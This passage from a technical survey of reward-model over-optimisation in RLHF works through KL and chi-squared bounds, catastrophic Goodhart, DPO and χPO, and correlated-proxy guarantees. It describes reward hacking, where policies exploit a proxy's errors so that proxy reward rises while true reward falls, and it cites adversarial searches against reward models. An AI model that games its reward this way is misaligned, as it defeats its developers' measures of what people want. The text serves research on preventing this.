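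Some of the extra KL seems to be wasted. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest average reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence, without training, by exponentially reweighting 10,000 reference responses per prompt. They compared real methods with this limit on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they measured. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even in the best run from a search over training settings. These comparisons use the reward that the methods optimised, so they don't show which method keeps more gold reward.

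The KL values for best-of-n are uncertain, because Gao and colleagues calculated them with a formula that can overestimate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* constructs cases in which the true divergence rises in steps. In one of them, the best of 200 possible responses has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second best 1 in 1,000. The true divergence levels off until $n$ is large enough for the samples to include the next of these responses, while the formula's value keeps rising. A plot based on the formula would put such points too far to the right.

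A KL budget is the maximum divergence that developers allow. These results mean that a budget chosen from best-of-n experiments would probably stop reinforcement learning well before true reward peaks.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that never train a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. These methods treat the policy as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective and derive the reward for which it would be optimal. That reward is the policy's log-ratio to the reference multiplied by the penalty weight, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy directly on human choices, so that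 the preferred response in each pair gains probability relative to the rejected one. IPO and SLiC apply different loss functions to the same quantity.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty weights for each method. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset (the win rate), using 256 held-out posts and showing the two summaries in random order.

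Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three methods. With weak KL penalties, models often did best about a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse for the rest of it. IPO was the least affected. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, but in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so the result may be another case of larger reward models being harder to exploit.

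The reinforcement-learning formula, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ but don't show which of these two formulas describes it better.

Win rates are also a different quantity from gold reward, so the fitted coefficients can't be compared with those of Gao and colleagues. Win rates depend on the opponent, and because they can't exceed 100%, the curve has to flatten for a strong policy even if its summaries keep improving. GPT-4 may also share some of the policy's biases, such as favouring longer answers.

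Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss function that many different policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference gives those two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest for any policy that also does so. One such policy gives each 50%, and another gives almost everything to the third response, which no one has rated. The training loss is the same for both policies, and in the experiments it had no strong relationship with win rate.

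### Why the gain grows with the square root of KL

None of these fits explains why the square root of KL should matter, but Aouad and colleagues prove that it limits how much gold reward a policy can gain. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the reference policy's response probabilities do not depend on reward.

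The proof starts from a fact about the KL-penalised objective. With a penalty weight of 1 and any reward $f$, the highest value of that objective is $\log Z$, the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference. So every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}].$$

Now let $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. The left side becomes $t$ times the policy's gain. On the right, the divergence is at most the budget $K$. For a normal distribution, the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so its logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

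$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and their sum is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats.

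*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* had already proved this ceiling for a wider class of rewards, called sub-Gaussian, for which the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t$. The proof uses only this property. Here $\sigma$ bounds the tails and may be larger than the standard deviation. In the earlier toy example, where only "Yes!" scores a point, a penalty weight of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.23 at a KL divergence of 0.28 nats. The standard deviation under the reference is 0.22, which would give a ceiling of 0.16, below the actual gain. Any reward between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.5$, which gives a valid ceiling of 0.37. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, the ceiling has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence, so the reward can grow faster than the square root of the divergence.

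Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an exact value for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. At this optimum the log-ratio is the reward divided by the penalty weight, minus a constant. Averaging it over the policy's responses gives one KL divergence, and averaging it over the reference's gives minus the other. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant and leaves

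$$\text{gain} = \text{penalty weight} \times \big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

In the toy example this is $0.5 \times (0.28 + 0.18) = 0.23$, as it should be.

The paper overstates its result when it claims that its formula disproves the square-root scaling. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference, the optimum shifts the whole reward distribution upwards. Both divergences then equal $\sigma^2/2$ divided by the square of the penalty weight, and the formula gives a gain of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For other rewards the gain can be lower, but the square-root ceiling still holds whenever the reward is sub-Gaussian.

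### How much the preference data can support

The square-root ceiling would apply even to a policy trained on the gold reward itself. Aouad and colleagues add a second ceiling, set by the amount of preference data. In their model, a given response is admissible for a prompt with probability $p$. When $p$ is high, comparisons collected for one prompt also help with others.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields $\mu$ on average. The policy can gain only by choosing a response that appears in the data and suits the prompt, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of these. Let $B$ be the amount by which the best of them exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The gain can't exceed the average of $B$. For any positive $t$,

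$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[B]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tB}] \le 1 + 2pM\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same expression as in the first proof, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The same choice of $t$ then gives

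$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Both ceilings hold, so the lower one limits the gain. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons and $p = 1$, they meet at $\log(600{,}001) \approx 13.3$ nats, where each allows a gain of 5.16 standard deviations. The KL ceiling is lower up to that divergence, and the data ceiling is lower beyond it. With only 600 comparisons, the ceilings meet at 7.1 nats and 3.77 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

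The paper recommends setting the budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$, but this leaves a wide range. It also proves that, for large budgets and datasets, comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses achieves a gain close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the data limit in this formula is 6.7 nats, half the 13.3 nats from the upper bound. The budget is also uncertain because no one has measured $p$ for real preference data. If $p$ were 0.01, the data limit from the upper bound would be 8.7 nats.

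### Testing the data law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, using 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each proxy, they found the $n$ at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward and recorded that peak. They repeated this with exponential reweighting of the same responses, which imitates ideal KL-penalised training.

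They then fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the peaks of ten proxies and compared it with three other formulas. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each formula accounts for, in four of the settings. In the noisy settings, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
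|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The paper's figure of 97% to 99% applies only to the noiseless labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to human ones, the fits range from 94.7% to 96.3%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, because $\log M$ only doubles over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line over so short an interval. Tests on individual prompts favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but found no significant difference for the smallest proxy.

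The experiment tests the shape of the law more than its level, because the intercept and slope are free parameters in the fit but not in the theoretical ceiling. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed for the four prompts the paper examined, so the law seems to hold somewhat beyond its assumptions.

The experiment's design limits what the fits can show. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Best-of-n with 8,192 draws reaches only about 8 nats, so the experiment couldn't check whether 300,000 comparisons stop providing useful information near 13 nats. The researchers also didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning, where reward changes differently as KL grows.

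### A ceiling does not predict a fall

Beyond the point where the two ceilings meet, the combined ceiling is flat, so a larger KL budget can't raise the highest possible gain. This doesn't imply that gold reward will fall.

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the proofs use a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so optimising the proxy with a larger KL budget never lowers the average gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that adding independent noise to the gold reward doesn't cause a fall either, if both are normally distributed. The expected gold reward then always rises with the proxy score, by half a point for each point if the gold reward and the noise have equal variance. They attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to proxies that fail on responses unlike those the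 proxies were trained on.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a minimal example of a proxy that does cause true reward to fall. There are three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first and second 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the standard fit raises its score above the first response's without limit, because nothing in the data contradicts the result.

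Suppose training stops when the proxy scores for the three responses are 1, 0 and 3, and the reference gives them probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the KL penalty weakens.

| Penalty weight | KL (nats) | Probability of the third response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 1% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
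| 1/2 | 1.75 | 49% | 1.93 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 3.78 | 89% | 2.77 | 0.11 |

At first the policy mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first, and the true reward rises. The third response starts out too rare to matter, but its probability grows fastest, and the true reward falls as it becomes the most likely response. Where the true reward peaks depends on how rare the third response was at the start and how much the proxy overrates it, and KL divergence doesn't measure either of these.

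*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a formula in which the upper bound on gold reward falls. The formula subtracts a penalty from the square-root term because the proxy is assumed to overestimate gold reward increasingly as the policy drifts. The paper does not derive this growing overestimate, which causes the fall. The penalty also contains the KL divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward, which no one can compute in practice.

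The same paper's square-root bound limits how far the gold reward can fall, because it applies in both directions. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, a policy's average can't fall more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ below the reference's. This limit is $\sigma$ at 0.5 nats but $5.7\sigma$ at 16 nats, which is too loose to be of much use.

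## When can true reward fail although KL divergence stays small?

If a proxy occasionally makes huge errors, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero and gain nothing in true reward. The square-root ceiling on reward does not apply here, because it assumes that extreme rewards are extremely rare under the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the proxy's error. They show that whether this failure can occur depends largely on the tail of $X$, meaning how quickly the probability of a large error shrinks as the error grows.

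### Light and heavy tails

An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if the probability $P(X>t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ increases, so that $e^{st}\,P(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. A distribution whose tail probability is $1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The proof of the square-root ceiling used the average of $e^{tR}$ under the reference. For a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite for every positive $t$, so the inequality holds but sets no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that no limit exists. If a heavy-tailed reward has a finite mean, then for any target average reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the reference, however small, some distribution meets both.

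Their construction picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of rewards above it to $a/t$, without changing the relative frequencies above or below the threshold. These rewards all exceed $t$, so they add at least $a$ to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{a}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

With an exponential tail, $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$, so $-\log P(X>t)$ equals $t$ and the KL divergence stays near $a$ nats at any threshold. With a heavy tail, $-\log P(X>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence falls to zero as the threshold rises. The same construction works for a language model if we multiply the probability of every response that scores above the threshold by the same factor.

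For light-tailed rewards, by contrast, a KL divergence near zero keeps the mean reward close to its starting value. So if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true reward than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

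In the theorem, true reward fails to improve, whereas in experiments gold reward falls. At 0.02 nats, the mean of a sub-Gaussian true reward can drop by at most $0.2\sigma$. A larger loss at this divergence requires a true reward with a heavy lower tail, where a few very rare responses do immense harm. The same construction then shows that a policy can greatly increase expected harm while its KL divergence stays small.

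### An error with tail probability $1/t^2$

Suppose the proxy's error is at least 1 and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Its mean is 2, and errors above one million have a probability of $10^{-12}$ and a mean of two million. A policy now moves 0.001 of its probability to responses with errors above one million. Its expected proxy reward rises by about $0.001 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}000$, all of it error, while the KL divergence is

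$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\ln 0.999 \approx 0.021 - 0.001 = 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

The table shows this policy in the middle row, with two others that gain the same proxy reward. The limit on MMD is twice the probability moved, assuming a kernel bounded by 1.

| Errors above | Probability moved there | Rise in proxy reward | KL (nats) | MMD, at most | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
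| $10^4$ | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 | $10^6$ |
| $10^6$ | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 | $10^6$ |
| $10^8$ | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | $10^6$ |

KL and MMD are both too small to reveal the change in the middle row, and both shrink further as the policy relies on rarer and larger errors. The chi-squared divergence squares the probability moved and divides by the reference's probability, so it is $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or one million. If the tail were exponential, moving 0.001 of the probability to errors above one million would give a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats, which would be easy to notice.

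A sample may not reveal the chi-squared value either. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 responses from the policy comes from the extreme group, and the chi-squared estimate would then be about −0.001.

Best-of-n can't produce such a policy at any practical $n$, because it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as the reference model does. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of up to 5.9 nats, about 300 times that of the policy above. With this error distribution, it would still raise the expected error by only about 54 if it selected on error alone.

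### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also give a reassuring theorem that if $X$ and $V$ are light-tailed and independent and $V$ has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The proof in the paper's appendix is circular because one step assumes that the true reward becomes infinite. Independence allows a simpler argument wherever the optimum exists. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{U/\beta}$, which is $e^{X/\beta}$ times $e^{V/\beta}$. Because $X$ and $V$ are independent, the factor for $X$ doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so the true reward is the same as if the policy had been trained on $V$ alone.

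The conclusion fails without independence. If the error is always $-2V$, the proxy equals $-V$, and training lowers the true reward as far as it can, even though both tails are light. In a subtler example from the paper, the error averages zero at every level of true reward. $V$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is always zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. The paper states that the average $V$ among responses above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It tends to 1, because a response with $V$ near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass, but the average stops improving in either case.

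Selecting responses above a proxy threshold is a rough model of best-of-n, and the paper proves two theorems about it. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward $V$, and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches the reference's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward, which is the sum of $V$ and the error, is then almost always due to a large error. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, the average true reward of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided $V$ has no upper bound.

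### Tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed.

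Random sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, so a further test used a method designed for attacking language models to search for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. This makes it a very poor exploit, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

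The measurements are of the proxy's scores, not its errors. Heavy-tailed errors could cancel with a heavy-tailed true reward, but this seems unlikely. A reward model with a finite input length has a maximum score, so strictly it cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if that maximum is very large and the distribution looks heavy-tailed below it.

If reward models are light-tailed, catastrophic Goodhart doesn't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and true reward, since selecting for high error may also select for features that people dislike. They note that their theorem proves only that bad low-KL policies exist. Training with a fixed penalty weight may well follow a different path, on which KL and true reward both grow.

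Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also found that open reward models appear approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it raw token numbers without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the Skywork scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This doesn't establish a heavy tail in the theorem's sense, because an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one, but it suggests that the tail's shape depends on which responses the policy explores.

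### Why chi-squared controls the error

Let $\rho(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability ratio. It averages 1 under the reference, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of $(\rho-1)^2$. For any error $X$ with mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$ under the reference,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu_X = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\rho-1)(X-\mu_X)\big] \le \sqrt{\chi^2}\;\sigma_X.$$

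The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product can't exceed the product of the root-mean-square values. So a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can't raise the average error by more than one standard deviation, whatever the shape of the tail, as long as $\sigma_X$ is finite.

An error with tail probability $1/t^3$ is heavy-tailed, so a limit on KL divergence does not bound its mean. But its variance is only 0.75, so raising its mean by 1,500 would take a chi-squared divergence of at least three million. The $1/t^2$ error just misses the finite-variance condition, so in theory no chi-squared limit bounds its mean. But if the reward model caps errors, the variance is finite and grows very slowly with the cap. The standard deviation is only about 5 with a cap of one million, and about 10 with a cap of $10^{22}$. A chi-squared limit would therefore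 still work well for any real reward model with this kind of tail.

Zhang and colleagues extend this to Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They prove that these divergences limit the gain in proxy reward when its tail shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This covers many heavy tails, but not power-law tails such as $1/t^2$. The theorem doesn't show that true reward is preserved.

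### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the Cauchy–Schwarz argument into a guarantee about true reward. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $c$ with the true reward is positive under the reference policy, which they call the base policy. The proxy and the true reward may still disagree by any amount on behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

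To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and call them $P$ (proxy) and $T$ (true). The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $P - cT$, which has variance $1-c^2$. By the inequality above, a policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \ge \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

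If the right side is above zero, true reward has risen. The largest possible rise in $P$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so this guarantee holds only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of that maximum. The fraction is 60% for a correlation of 0.8 and 95% for a correlation of 0.3, so with a weak proxy the rise in $P$ must be close to the maximum.

In the earlier example with three responses, one lucky comparison led the proxy to overrate a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, but the proxy's correlation with true reward is still 0.85. When the KL penalty weight was 1/3, true reward fell by 0.39. The bound for that policy allows a fall of 0.40, so it is nearly exact.

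Penalising chi-squared instead changes the optimal policy to

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\max(0,\; r(y)-\tau)}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is twice the penalty weight and $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability ratio now rises in a straight line with the proxy reward instead of exponentially. With $\lambda = 0.525$, the policy gives the good response 94% of the time and the overrated one 6%, so the true reward is 0.94. The best that any KL penalty achieves in this example is 0.66. A weak enough chi-squared penalty fails too, and at $\lambda = 0.02$ the policy gives almost nothing but the overrated response.

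Developers must know $c$ to compute the guarantee, which requires some measurements of true reward on the reference's behaviour. The guarantee also requires both rewards to have finite variance.

### Visited states as well as actions

For an agent that acts repeatedly, Laidlaw and colleagues measure the chi-squared divergence between policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Penalties on actions alone compare the choices two policies make in the same state and average the differences over steps.

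Suppose an insulin controller picks the lower of two doses 55% of the time instead of 50%. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per decision. But over 1,000 decisions the expected number of low doses rises from 500 to 550, an increase of more than three standard deviations, and the patient's glucose may settle at a level that the original controller almost never produced. The paper proves that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action distributions can guarantee true reward.

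The two kinds of comparison are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, because that response leads to no later states. They would differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small grid world and RLHF. In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. A separate network, trained to distinguish the policy's states from the reference's, estimated the occupancy divergence. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for four of the settings; the traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

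| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

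In the pandemic and glucose settings, switching from action to occupancy divergence mattered much more than switching from KL to chi-squared. For RLHF, the advantage of chi-squared over KL is 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The figures also use the best penalty weight for each method, and choosing that weight requires the true reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) criticises this method for training against one fixed proxy when many proxies would have the same correlation with the true reward. Its own method trains against the worst reward consistent with that correlation, and the paper reports better worst-case performance and stability.

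### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Chi-squared can be preferable even when errors aren't extreme. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$, which rules out heavy tails, and studies errors caused by too little data.

A policy's average probability ratio, $C = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho] = 1+\chi^2$, measures how well the reference's responses cover it, with a lower $C$ meaning better coverage. In the three-response example, always giving the good response has $C = 1/0.495 \approx 2$, while always giving the overrated one has $C = 100$. Data from the reference contain about 50 times as many examples of the good response as of the overrated one. An ideal method should need only enough data to cover the good policy it is compared with, but methods such as DPO can need enough to cover every policy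 they might choose, including the bad ones.

χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. The KL term is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to zero, which breaks the derivation that lets DPO work without a reward model. The combined penalty limits the optimal policy's probability ratio to roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, whereas a KL penalty alone allows $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

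The theorem says that, with high probability, χPO's true reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is the comparison policy's coverage value and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent. $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between the rewards that these policies imply. The result also requires that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the responses come from the reference, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that developers tune $\beta$ using $C$, which they don't know. Without that knowledge the guarantee weakens from $\sqrt{C}$ to $C$. The exponential factor alone is about 22,000 when $R_{\max}=5$, so the theorem is better evidence about how the loss scales than about its size.

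On Reddit summaries, the best setting of χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and the best setting of DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. When training went too far, with $\beta = 0.005$ and four passes through the data, χPO still won 51.6% but DPO won only 0.5%. With $\beta = 0.05$, χPO's win rate also fell with more training, from 56.5% after one pass to 48.0% after four.

### What caution costs

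Chi-squared heavily penalises making a rare response common, whether the response is good or bad. If the reference writes a correct proof once in a million attempts and the trained policy does so half the time, KL is 6.2 nats but chi-squared is 250,000. A tight limit on chi-squared therefore suits a reference that already gives good responses fairly often, but it would block much of what training could gain by making rare good responses common.

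In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested rules for choosing among up to 1,024 responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Rules based on KL tended to over-optimise as the number of responses grew, while the chi-squared rule stayed robust but soon stopped improving. Their method chooses a rule between the two for each prompt, according to how many responses score near the maximum. They call a prompt heavy-tailed when many responses score that high. This is unrelated to Kwa and colleagues' definition, since all the rewards here are bounded.

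Comparing penalties also requires separating the effect of their kind from the effect of their strength. Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially by raising a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. All the runs used the same penalty weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalties were stronger as well as different in kind.

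### The matching bound for MMD

MMD has a similar guarantee, because it is the largest gap that a weighted sum of the kernel's features can show when the weight vector has a length of at most 1. If a reward $r$ is a weighted sum of the features, and $\|r\|$ is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big| \le \|r\|\;\mathrm{MMD}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

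In the toy example with the position-counting kernel, a reward of one point for an exclamation mark is one of the features, so its norm is at most 1. The change in average reward therefore can't exceed the MMD of 0.62, and it is actually 0.32. A reward of one point for "Yes!" alone depends on both positions together, so it is not a weighted sum of these features. No multiple of the MMD can bound the change in this reward, because the earlier pair of models that never give the same response has an MMD of zero under this kernel, but their average rewards differ by 0.5.

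A finite norm means that the reward is smooth in the kernel's sense, so that similar responses must get similar scores:

$$|r(y)-r(y')| \le \|r\|\sqrt{k(y,y)+k(y',y')-2k(y,y')}.$$

If a correct and an incorrect answer differ by one point in reward and the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.9, the norm is at least 2.2, and at a similarity of 0.999 it is at least 22. When the kernel is bounded by 1, the norm is also at least as large as the highest score. In the heavy-tail example, the MMD was at most 0.002 and the rise was 2,000, so the norm would have to be at least one million. It is in fact infinite, because the error in that example has no upper limit.

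The norm of a neural reward model is unknown. The network computes a score directly from the text, and its training does not express that score as a weighted sum of the kernel's features or limit the weights. The norm depends on the scores of all possible responses, including unsampled ones. Developers can calculate the smallest norm that fits the scores in a sample, but this is only a lower bound, which can rise with each new response, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. With an embedding kernel, the norm may not be finite, because two texts with the same embedding can receive different scores. Bounding a loss of true reward would require the norm of the true reward, which is even harder to know. Zhang and colleagues list integral probability metrics, the family that includes MMD, among the directions for further work on controlling tails.

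## Can a growing distance warn that true reward is falling?

A growing distance from the reference can warn developers that the reward model is scoring unfamiliar responses, but it can't show whether true reward is falling. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the main study that uses MMD in RLHF, tracks this distance with KL divergence. It uses MMD to compare the scores that the proxy and gold reward models give to the policy's responses. This MMD is large when the two sets of scores have different distributions, which can happen at any distance between the policy and its reference.

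### MMD between proxy and gold scores

Wolf and colleagues studied iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and train a policy against it. Repeating these steps might help because, as Ackermann and colleagues argue, a reward model fitted to the reference's responses becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them.

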